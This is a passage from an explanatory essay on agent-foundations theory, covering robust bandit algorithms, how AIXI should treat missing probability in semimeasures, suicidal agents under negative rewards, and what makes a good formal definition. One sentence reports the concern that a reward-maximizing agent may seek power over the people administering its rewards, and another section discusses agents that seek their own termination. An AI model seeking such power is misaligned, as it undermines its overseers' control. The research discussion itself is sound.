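The 2025 algorithms may also take far too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with an efficient algorithm. In this case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. Their first algorithm repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds before revising its estimate, and its regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that revises its estimate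 as soon as the outcomes deviate too far from it.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve thousands of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in other dimensions) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general solid with flat faces. In both cases, finding the action with the best worst case is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

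## The AIXI agent when its probabilities do not sum to one

Kosoy and Appel chose sets of distributions so that an agent could cope with a world that none of its hypotheses describes. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, may instead need such sets because some of its hypotheses stop making predictions partway through, which leaves part of the probability unassigned.

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, simpler environments get exponentially more weight. If one environment's shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's, it starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. AIXI updates these probabilities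 by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves as a theoretical limit. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score on one formal measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

### Why probability goes missing

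*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) describes infinite loops as one obstacle to computing AIXI. A program may print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify and discard all such programs, because that would solve the halting problem, so AIXI keeps every program.

Suppose there are only two programs, each with weight ½, and they print bits instead of percepts. The first prints 1 forever. The second tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the program prints 0 forever, and if it lands tails, the program loops forever without printing anything. The first bit is therefore 1 with probability ½ and 0 with probability ¼, and with the remaining probability of ¼, no bit is printed.

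A *semimeasure* ν gives each finite string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence starts with x. The probabilities of the strings that extend x by one symbol may add up to less than ν(x), and the difference is the *semimeasure loss* at x, which is always zero for an ordinary probability distribution. In the example, the loss before the first bit is ¼.

### What a history that stops is worth

Even for rewards, the missing probability once led to two definitions of an agent's expected total reward, which *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares. The older, *iterative* definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. The *recursive* definition multiplies each reward by the probability that the history gets that far. The two agree if there is no semimeasure loss.

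Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. The first action is worth more under the recursive definition but nothing under the iterative one, so an agent using the iterative definition chooses the second. This looks like a good test example against the iterative definition, but Leike and Hutter rejected that definition mainly because the recursive one makes a nearly optimal agent easier to approximate. They declined to debate whether an environment can really end.

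With the recursive definition, missing probability is harmless as long as the goal is a sum of non-negative rewards. A history that stops is worth the rewards received so far. It would be worth the same if it continued with a reward of 0 in every step, which is the worst possible continuation if 0 is a possible reward. The value is therefore the same whether we interpret missing probability as the agent's death or as an unknown future about which we assume the worst.

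The agreement can end once the agent has other goals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let the agent have any continuous utility function on whole histories. One of their reasons is that an agent that maximizes an external reward signal may seek power over the people who administer the rewards.

A utility function defined only on endless histories assigns no value to a history that stops. Suppose an agent wants quiet. We could add 2^(−t) for each step t without an alarm, or start from 1 and subtract 2^(−t) for each step t with an alarm. The two totals are equal for every endless history. But if the history stops after three quiet steps, the first total is 7/8 and the second is 1. The choice between them depends on what the missing probability means.

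### Death, ignorance and normalization

On the *death* reading, the semimeasure loss at a finite history x is the probability that the history ends at x. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. Expected utility becomes an ordinary Lebesgue integral, but the utility function must also be defined on every finite history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does something similar for a single draw by assigning the missing probability to an extra symbol.

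On the *ignorance* reading, the history continues and the agent has no idea how. The semimeasure then stands for a credal set, which contains every distribution over endless histories that gives each event at least the probability ν gives it. In the example with two programs, the probability that the first bit is 1 can be anything from ½ to ¾. To evaluate a non-negative utility function f, Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*:

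∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that f is at least b, and a history that stops counts towards it only if all its continuations have a utility of at least b. The integral is the expected value for an ordinary distribution, but for the semimeasures used here it is the lowest expected value over the credal set, if f is bounded. We can also calculate it by giving each finite history the utility of its worst continuation and taking the ordinary expected value.

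The Choquet integral violates the third of Lebesgue's six conditions, that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. For example, a bet that pays 1 if the first bit is 1 is worth ½, and a bet that pays 1 if it is 0 is worth ¼. Together the two bets are worth 1 rather than ¾, because one of them is sure to pay.

*Normalization* redistributes the missing probability so that the total is one. At each step, Ray Solomonoff's version divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum. The ½ and ¼ in the example become ⅔ and ⅓. We could also normalize each program separately before combining them. The second program would then print 0 with certainty, and each bit would have probability ½. Wyeth and Hutter don't think there is a canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

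All three readings give the usual expected utility if no probability is missing. They are therefore rival generalizations of it.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment has two actions, 1 and 2. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the history with probability ½, before that step's reward, and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward in step t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights sum to 1.

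The cautious policy, which always takes action 1, has value 1 on every reading because no probability is missing. The risky policy always takes action 2. It has a different value on each reading:

- *Death.* The agent receives the reward in step t only if it survives t risks, which has probability 2^(−t). The value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.
- *Ignorance.* In step t, the reward is 2 with probability 2^(−t). Otherwise it is unknown, so the agent assumes the lowest possible reward, 1. The average is 1 + 2^(−t), and the value is 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/3.
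- *Normalization.* After action 2, the only possible percept has probability ½. Dividing by the total makes it certain, so the agent expects 2 in every step, and the value is 2.

Wyeth and Hutter give the values 1 and 2/3. They say only that the Choquet integral is more than 2/3, because 0 isn't a possible reward. The values 4/3 and 2 are calculated here from their definitions. An agent prefers the cautious policy if it interprets missing probability as death, and the risky policy under either of the other interpretations.

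On the ignorance reading, a policy's value depends on which rewards count as possible. Suppose we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, although the environment never gives it. The agent now assumes a reward of 0 instead of 1 after the history stops, so the risky policy's value falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent reverses its preference. This dependence is a serious weakness if the list is just a convention, but it is reasonable if the list represents real knowledge about what could happen.

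### Agents that seek termination

The death reading has a similar weakness, which *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) identified before Wyeth and Hutter's work. The paper showed that semimeasure loss affects an agent's choices in the same way as a chance of entering a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever. This 0 follows from the recursive definition, so nobody has to program it into the agent.

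In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward never changes which policy is best. It can when the probabilities sum to less than one, because the missing probability is treated as the chance of death, and the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are all non-negative and some action has positive value. If its rewards are all negative, it takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever there is one, because 0 is better than anything it could get by surviving.

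The perilous environment shows the same effect when we subtract a constant from both rewards.

| Possible rewards | Cautious policy | Risky, death | Risky, ignorance | Risky, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 0, 1 and 2 (0 never occurs) | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 | −1 |

Subtracting 1 from each reward turns the first row into the third. This reverses the agent's preference on the death reading, but on the ignorance reading the risky policy stays exactly 1/3 ahead, because the lowest possible reward shifts along with the others. For negative utilities, the Choquet integral has an additional term that ensures this. In the last row, the death reading gives the risky policy a higher value than normalization does, so the chance of dying adds to the policy's value.

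An agent that assumes the worst about missing probability never seeks termination for its own sake, because no continuation is worse than the one it assumes. Normalization also makes the agent's choices independent of any constant added to every reward. But it makes the agent indifferent to the risk that the history ends, which is bad if the history really can end. Normalization is also undefined for an action that is certain to end the history, because the total probability it divides by is 0. AIXI's full mixture avoids this last problem, because some program always predicts another percept.

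Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safety device. Such an agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

They also found that AIXI becomes ever more confident of surviving, however dangerous its environment is. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to the perilous environment and to a version where action 2 is safe. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds in favour of the safe version double, so after ten steps they are 1,024 to 1. Only the agent's death could move the odds the other way, and the agent can't learn from that. In the long run, AIXI's predictions about its own path approach those of the normalized environment. It may still believe that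 other actions would kill it, because if it always avoids a cliff, for instance, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

### Is missing probability really death?

Martin and colleagues argued that their interpretation is natural because an agent without a new percept can't act again. They also took the equivalence with a state of zero reward as a sign that they had captured something fundamental about death. The equivalence shows that two ways of describing death agree, but not that a looping program describes a death.

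Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. AIXI's mixture could be an effective way to combine many predictors, none of which has to be true. On that view, a program that stops printing has only failed to predict what comes next. An agent's destruction also doesn't have to end the history in AIXI's model, because a program could represent it by printing blank percepts forever.

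This is a good reason to doubt the death reading, but it supports normalization as much as it supports assuming the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism", and suggest that one might look for a philosophically justified normalization instead. *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary that Wyeth published in December 2025, presents the results as one line of evidence that might make pessimism natural, with implications that need further study.

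### Computability and optimal policies

Wyeth and Hutter's evidence for the Choquet integral is mathematical. First, it preserves the standard theory. If rewards are non-negative and include 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted total equals the recursive value. The first row of the table shows why the rewards must include 0. But the death reading gives the recursive value for every set of rewards, so preserving the standard theory is, on its own, a reason to prefer the death reading.

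The second advantage is computability. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value, though we may not know how close any estimate is. The probabilities in AIXI's mixture have this property because running the programs for longer can only reveal more output. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value also has it if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable.

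Suppose a program has printed three percepts and is still running. We provisionally count its probability as missing after the third percept, and so assume the worst continuation. If a fourth percept appears, it rules out some continuations, and the worst of those that remain can't be worse than before, so the estimate stays the same or rises. On the death reading, the estimate can also fall, because if rewards are negative, a program that seemed to have stopped looks worse when it prints another percept.

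It is less clear how much this matters. *Limit computability*, a weaker property, requires only that the estimates approach the true value, even if they go up and down on the way. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is enough to approximate a nearly optimal AIXI, so the stronger property doesn't improve that result. The stronger property can still help prove that a computable version of AIXI approaches the ideal one.

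Normalized probabilities are no longer lower semicomputable. If they were, we could also bound any of them from above by subtracting lower bounds for the alternatives from 1. They would then be fully computable, which Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) rules out. But they are still limit computable, and according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the normalized version of Solomonoff's distribution predicts just as well as the original. A learning agent mainly needs the probability of the next percept given the past, and Leike and Hutter show that this is limit computable, but nothing stronger, with or without normalization.

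A third consideration, whether an optimal policy exists, doesn't help to choose between the death reading and the Choquet integral, because one always exists under both if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history nearly fixes its utility. Wyeth and Hutter require it to exclude cases like the following. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in step t gives utility 1 − 1/t, while never pressing it gives 0. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. This utility function isn't continuous, because after any number of steps without pressing, the final utility could still be close to 1 or be 0.

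The ignorance reading also avoids the problem in the previous section's urn example, where the agent abandons its plan. Once each finite history is assigned the utility of its worst continuation, the Choquet value is an ordinary expected utility, so a policy that is best at the start remains best as percepts arrive, except in cases with probability zero. This holds only if the agent updates the semimeasure itself instead of applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set.

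### Doing without semimeasures

The three readings would always agree if every hypothesis kept predicting forever. One way to ensure this is to use a programming language in which every program is guaranteed to produce its next output. Katayama showed that the value of each action is then computable to any desired precision. But no such language can express every computable environment, so the agent is no longer universal in AIXI's sense.

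In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (August 2026), Wyeth found a way to keep all computable environments. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that no mixture of exactly the computable probability distributions is limit computable. Wyeth disproved this with an algorithm developed with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter.

The algorithm converts every program into a proper distribution. It runs the program in stages and collects the program's bounds on each string's probability. If the program computes a distribution, the bounds converge to it and the conversion changes nothing. If the program gets stuck or contradicts itself, it has supplied only finitely many bounds, and a fixed rule fills in the rest. Nobody can tell at any given stage whether a program is permanently stuck or just slow, so the estimates may need revising in either direction, but they converge.

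Like Solomonoff's distribution, the new mixture predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in the long run. It isn't lower semicomputable, but Wyeth argues that this may matter little, since the probabilities used for learning are only limit computable in both cases. An AIXI agent built on the mixture would need no theory of finite histories. Wyeth adds that the result arguably undermines the case for treating Solomonoff's distribution as the one canonical starting point.

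Some arbitrariness remains because a program that gets stuck still has weight, and the rule for filling in the missing bounds determines which distribution receives it. A few weeks before Wyeth's proof, AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organization that Wyeth helped to start, listed two related questions as open: how an ideal predictor should normalize the universal distribution, and whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's. The proof supplies a candidate predictor for the second question but doesn't show that this predictor is better than Solomonoff's.

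## What researchers say a good formal definition must do

The arguments about AIXI's missing probability appealed to computability, preserving an older theory, and intuitions about death. Researchers in agent foundations have also described more generally what they want from a definition. According to *Deconfusion*, a short introduction to the field's aims, they have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but are still too confused to find the definitions. They also disagree about which properties matter most.

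### Definitions that survive optimization

John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that researchers should look for the "true name" of a concept, a formula that keeps working when somebody optimizes hard against it. Such a formula is meant to withstand Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. In Wentworth's example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded total weight and got heavy, useless ones.

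Wentworth's example of a formula that holds up is *mutual information*, applied to a problem in electronics. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a device leaks a radio signal, and its designers want the signal to reveal nothing about a secret number x. Requiring zero correlation between the two is not enough. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is x², the correlation is zero, but anyone who picks up the signal learns whether x is 0. The mutual information in this case is about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in x. If it were zero, the signal and x would be independent, and no analysis of the signal could help an eavesdropper learn x.

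One commenter objected that this guarantee covers only the signal. Suppose the secret is a random bit, the device's electricity use is another, and the signal shows whether the two are equal. The signal then has zero mutual information with the secret, but an eavesdropper who also reads the electricity meter can work out the secret. (Three bits related in this way also violated composition in the section on finite factored sets.) So even with the formula, the designers still have to decide what an eavesdropper might observe.

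Another objection was that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors do no harm if they are small everywhere. If a proxy never differs from an option's true value by more than ε, the option with the best proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the proxy can overrate the first and underrate the second by at most ε each. Goodhart's law applies when a proxy is badly wrong somewhere, often in cases unlike those where people checked it.

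Wentworth would recognize a true name by looking for a proof, and ideally experiments, showing that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept. This is a sensible test, but the proof is the hard part. A definition may survive optimization because it is right, but knowing that doesn't help much in finding one. A commenter made this point by comparing defining a true name as something that survives optimization to defining inertia as resistance to being pushed, and Wentworth largely agreed.

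A definition can also be robust, meaning that its arbitrary details don't matter. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. Changing the number of symbols or letting the tape run in both directions doesn't change which functions such machines can compute. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, which looks nothing like a machine, yields the same functions. AIXI is less robust, because its initial probabilities depend on a choice of programming language, and a bad enough choice can ruin its behaviour.

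A theory whose details are robust may still be impractical. It is easier to use if an agent can learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified, and if the theory has a smooth approximation that gradient-based training can optimize. Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, are less general and arguably less elegant than AIXI, but engineers have used them far more. Requiring a smooth approximation is the most debatable of these criteria, since it favours definitions that suit today's training methods.

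### Theorems about performance

Kosoy wants a definition to lead to theorems about how well agents can learn. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls this a "desiderata-first" approach. It starts from precise conditions that would make an algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them, whereas the more popular approach starts from an algorithm and tries to make it safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an overview of her research program.

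The main performance theorems are regret bounds, like those for infra-Bayesian agents. *Bayesian regret* is the average regret over all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. In a reply to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that a reinforcement learning algorithm is reasonable only if its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit for some natural choice of those probabilities. On this view, deep learning algorithms also satisfy such bounds, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right probabilities. Kosoy also treats regret bounds as evidence about definitions, and says a thesis on robust linear bandits strengthens confidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable.

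Learnability is a useful requirement because it rules out definitions that are too permissive. If a hypothesis can be anything, no algorithm can learn which one is true. But regret bounds also require assumptions about the world. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons on its first day and can't tell which is which. One gives a reward of 1 every day after that, and the other gives 0. Any algorithm will choose wrongly half the time, so its expected regret is ½ per day forever. A proof that regret vanishes has to exclude such *traps* or give the agent help, such as an advisor who knows how to avoid them. A real agent may face irreversible choices with no such help.

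Garrabrant and four colleagues defended their definition of logical induction by pointing to the number of wanted properties that follow from a single condition. They introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to describe how an agent with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it requires every theorem to have probability 1 from the start, even if nobody has found a proof.

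"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each statement, which is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A separate process keeps publishing new theorems. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it using a strategy that a program can compute quickly enough.

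Suppose the price of a statement fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.4 and sell it once the price was above 0.6, gaining at least 0.2 each time and never risking more than 0.4. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must converge. The price of a published theorem can't keep falling below 0.9 either, because a trader could then buy shares that are certain to gain at least 0.1. Other traders force the prices to obey the laws of probability in the limit. They also force the price of "this digit is a 7" to approach 1/10 for distant digits of π, if no fast method predicts those digits. The paper also proves that a computable logical inductor exists, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find prices that no trader can beat.

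The fact that so much follows from one condition is good evidence that the condition is natural. But the condition constrains only the long run. If we replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the market is still a logical inductor. Many different markets therefore satisfy the definition but disagree on any given day, and the definition doesn't determine how an agent should estimate a probability by a deadline. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run.

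### Working from examples

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes keeping collections of open problems and examples that any definition of agency or optimization should clarify. One problem is how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an optimizer. The examples include biological evolution, humans, an ideal gas at equilibrium, a ball rolling down a hill, and a bottle cap that keeps water from spilling. A new theory should also explain whatever existing theories explain well.

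Altair informally describes optimization as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. A ball that rolls into a valley and comes to rest through friction seems to qualify, because it ends up at the bottom from many starting points. A bottle cap also keeps the state of the water inside within a small region. Anyone who wants to exclude the ball and the cap has to say what evolution and humans have that they lack. Comparing examples like these is a good way to expose a vague idea, but hardly anyone has a firm view about bottle caps. The examples are more useful for rejecting a definition that leaves out humans than for choosing between two that include them.

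A commenter worried about how anyone would know whether such research was making real progress. Another replied that pressure for fast feedback can push people towards easy questions, and noted that Albert Einstein was puzzled by light at 16 but had no publishable theory until about ten years later.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, sees no use for experiments in this work and takes computability theory as the model. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could answer important questions about it without further observation, and they designed the first general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers. Altair thinks agent foundations also needs understanding more than data. The agents the field studies don't exist yet, and Altair holds that current AI models don't show the relevant behaviour.

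An anonymous commenter on *Agent foundations* disagreed, arguing that humans and current AI models are both agents in some respects and not in others. If a theory can't identify those respects, there is little reason to trust it about more powerful agents. This seems right, and the objection gets stronger as AI systems become more capable. The commenter also suspected that people overrate abstract theory because they hear about the mathematics that later proved useful and not about the much larger amount that didn't. Another commenter answered that most experiments don't produce anything useful either, and listed Turing machines and information theory among the successes of abstract thought.

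Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, has warned that formalizing too early can lock in the wrong concept. People may then prove theorems about the formula, and the more they prove, the more correct it looks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for "mechanistic" ways to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than by random sampling, but admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", one of its central terms. Meanwhile, it develops estimators for one type of network after another and reports learning something new each time.

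An exact definition is easier to refute than a vague one, which counts against Shimi's warning about early formalization. Beckers and Halpern could show that exact transformations are too permissive, and see where to repair them, only because Rubenstein and colleagues had defined them precisely. Early formalization does the most harm when nobody tests the resulting definition on new cases.

### Early signs of fruitfulness

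A definition can take over a century to prove fruitful, as the Legendre symbol did, but some show promise early, as Lebesgue's integral did within a few years. The definitions of computation showed promise because they picked out the same functions as computable, despite quite different starting points.

Wentworth looks for simple relations between separately defined concepts. One reason to trust the modern definition of force is its well-tested relation to mass and acceleration. In mathematics, a proof of such a relation is likewise a reason to trust the definitions. For example, the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets links orthogonality to independence.

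Early signs can also mislead. The small inductive dimension quickly led to an elegant theory, but topologists now rarely use it outside separable metric spaces.

If AI systems can do much of the proving, researchers could develop several rival generalizations before choosing one. They could check which of the old theorems still hold under each candidate and have the AI search for counterexamples. Garrabrant's conjecture that only one of three infinite extensions can satisfy all five laws is the kind of question they could study this way. In March 2026, an answer in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* still described AI as good for simple coding experiments and otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". That description already looks dated, since GPT-6 Astra has found the √T algorithm for robust bandits.

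*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 post, comes close to developing rival generalizations in parallel. In standard game theory, one can check many strategies by asking whether the player would ever gain by deviating once and then returning to the strategy. The post varies this test to define several new kinds of equilibrium, including ones in which people do badly because they fail to cooperate with their future selves. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance.

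Making proofs easier to produce should make it much easier to find out what each rival definition keeps and loses, but it won't determine which losses matter. Someone who shares Garrabrant's view of "all zeros?" and "all ones?" could accept Mayer's proofs and still prefer a definition that gives up the fundamental theorem.

### What counts as winning

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton argue that choosing the definition whose agents "win" offers very little guidance in such disputes. They are discussing rules for forming beliefs and making decisions, and they consider four things that "winning" could mean.

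- *Avoiding sure losses.* An agent shouldn't follow a plan that is certain to do worse than another. But an agent with a credal set can meet this standard by choosing any plan that no other plan beats under every distribution, and sticking to it. The standard therefore doesn't favour a single distribution over a set.
- *Doing well in the long run.* Regret bounds and logical induction describe agents that find out how they have done and can try again. Someone deciding how to influence the distant future can do neither.
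- *Having worked before.* Past success is a reason to expect more only if similar causes are still at work. Gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters without being a good guide to share prices. Beliefs about which causes are at work need a justification of their own.
- *Recommending what seems right.* If actions matter for their consequences, an intuition about which action a rule should recommend isn't in itself evidence that the action has good consequences.

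DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that people also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. A commenter replied that such principles are pragmatic too, because we would drop any of them that regularly led to false conclusions. DiGiovanni and Clifton had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the razor's past success supports using it tomorrow only if we already consider "it will keep working" more likely than "it will stop working tomorrow", and we usually do so because the first hypothesis is simpler.

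Their argument against using performance as the only standard is convincing, but performance can still eliminate candidates, as it does when a learner remains ignorant after a million draws from an urn. Their point about intuitions suggests treating test examples differently depending on where the examples come from. The volume of a ball is a strong test of a generalized factorial because we can calculate the volume in another way, whereas many examples about agents have no independent check.

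### One definition, several, or none

Choosing a single definition may also be the wrong aim. *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, a paper in the philosophy of science, lists ten concepts, including species, memory and health, that researchers once expected to have one correct definition and now often define in several ways. Chemists, for example, use three definitions of an acid. An acid releases hydrogen ions in water under Svante Arrhenius's definition, gives up a proton under the Brønsted-Lowry definition, and accepts a pair of electrons under Gilbert Lewis's. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it can be an acid only under Lewis's definition.

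The paper also explains how such splits arise. Someone proposes a definition to handle particular cases, critics find counterexamples, and someone else proposes another definition. Eventually, people notice that the older definitions still work well for the cases that inspired them, and stop asking which one is correct. Some then want to abandon the general term. The paper recommends deciding whether to do so separately for each term and debate.

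"Coherence" may be a term of this kind in agent foundations. It can mean that an agent's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, that its goals are consistent with one another, or merely that it doesn't keep undermining itself. In a discussion quoted in *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, one participant proposed listing all such properties, working out which are equivalent, correlated or independent, and giving each a good name. This seems worth doing whatever one thinks of pluralism. Pluralism works best when people can keep several definitions and translate between them, as with Itô's and Stratonovich's integrals. It helps less when someone is building an agent, because the agent needs a specific rule for updating its beliefs.

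*Toward a Kantian refutation*, an unfinished post from June 2026, raises the possibility that agency has no useful abstract definition. It says the field's progress hasn't made such a definition feel any closer, but acknowledges that nobody has shown one to be impossible. It takes Immanuel Kant's treatment of arguments for God's existence as a model for such a proof. Kant distinguished three concepts of God at different levels of abstraction and argued that none has enough content to support a proof that God exists.

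The post compares agency with computation, which people can study at four levels: what any machine could compute, how many steps a computation takes, what is feasible in our universe, and what physical chips do. Each level has enough content to support its own theorems or experiments. A Kantian refutation would list the possible definitions of agency at every level and show that none has enough content. Nobody has produced such a list, so the refutation is still only a plan.

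Fernand0, in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts from the same month, rejects the compromise that the field just needs more contact with experiments. He argues that agency may have a self-contained theory, as computation and numbers do, in which case experiments belong to its application. Otherwise agency is like houses, which have no rich general theory, and experimenters should study whatever is left once the confusion is gone. This choice is too simple as advice, because researchers don't yet know which case they are in, and a theory's failure to describe real agents would be evidence for the second. The anonymous critic of Altair thought that computation might be unusual in how well it can be formalized. Even if so, parts of agency such as learning and causation could still have good definitions, and most of the theorems so far are about such parts.

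### What mathematicians say about their own definitions

There is little systematic evidence about how mathematicians choose definitions. In *Definitions in practice*, Coumans and Consoli (2023) interviewed 13 research mathematicians in fields from logic to statistics, contacted mainly through Dutch universities. In interviews lasting from 56 minutes to nearly two hours, the mathematicians described definitions they had made, liked or disliked. Eleven said they create definitions themselves.

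The qualities interviewees valued in a definition depended heavily on its purpose. The tensor product, a way of combining two vector spaces, has a concrete definition that lists its elements and an abstract one that describes how it relates to other spaces. Interviewees preferred the concrete version for calculation and intuition, and the abstract one for short general proofs. They also valued simplicity and accessibility, and one replaced a definition that depended on arbitrary choices with one that didn't. Philosophical views mattered too. One interviewee preferred to define primes as numbers with exactly two divisors, because anyone can check this by listing the divisors, whereas the rule that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors refers to infinitely many products.

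Several of the 13 participants in Coumans and Consoli's interview study described a fairly linear process: they worked out which concept the problem needed, stated it precisely, then adapted the wording to their readers. Only some described the back-and-forth between proofs and definitions that Lakatos emphasized. But Cécile Ouvrier-Buffet, who had earlier interviewed eight mathematicians for research on teaching, concluded that proofs determine definitions. Coumans and Consoli warn that interviews record how people experience and rationalize their work, which may differ from what they did. Thirteen participants are also too few to show how common any view is.

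The examples are also a limited guide to choosing between rival generalizations, because most concern equivalent definitions of one concept, where the theorems stay the same. One interviewee did face such a choice. An existing extension of the concept of a topological space relied on large cardinals, infinite sets so big that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. The interviewee found this assumption too strong for the purpose and looked for a more natural extension.
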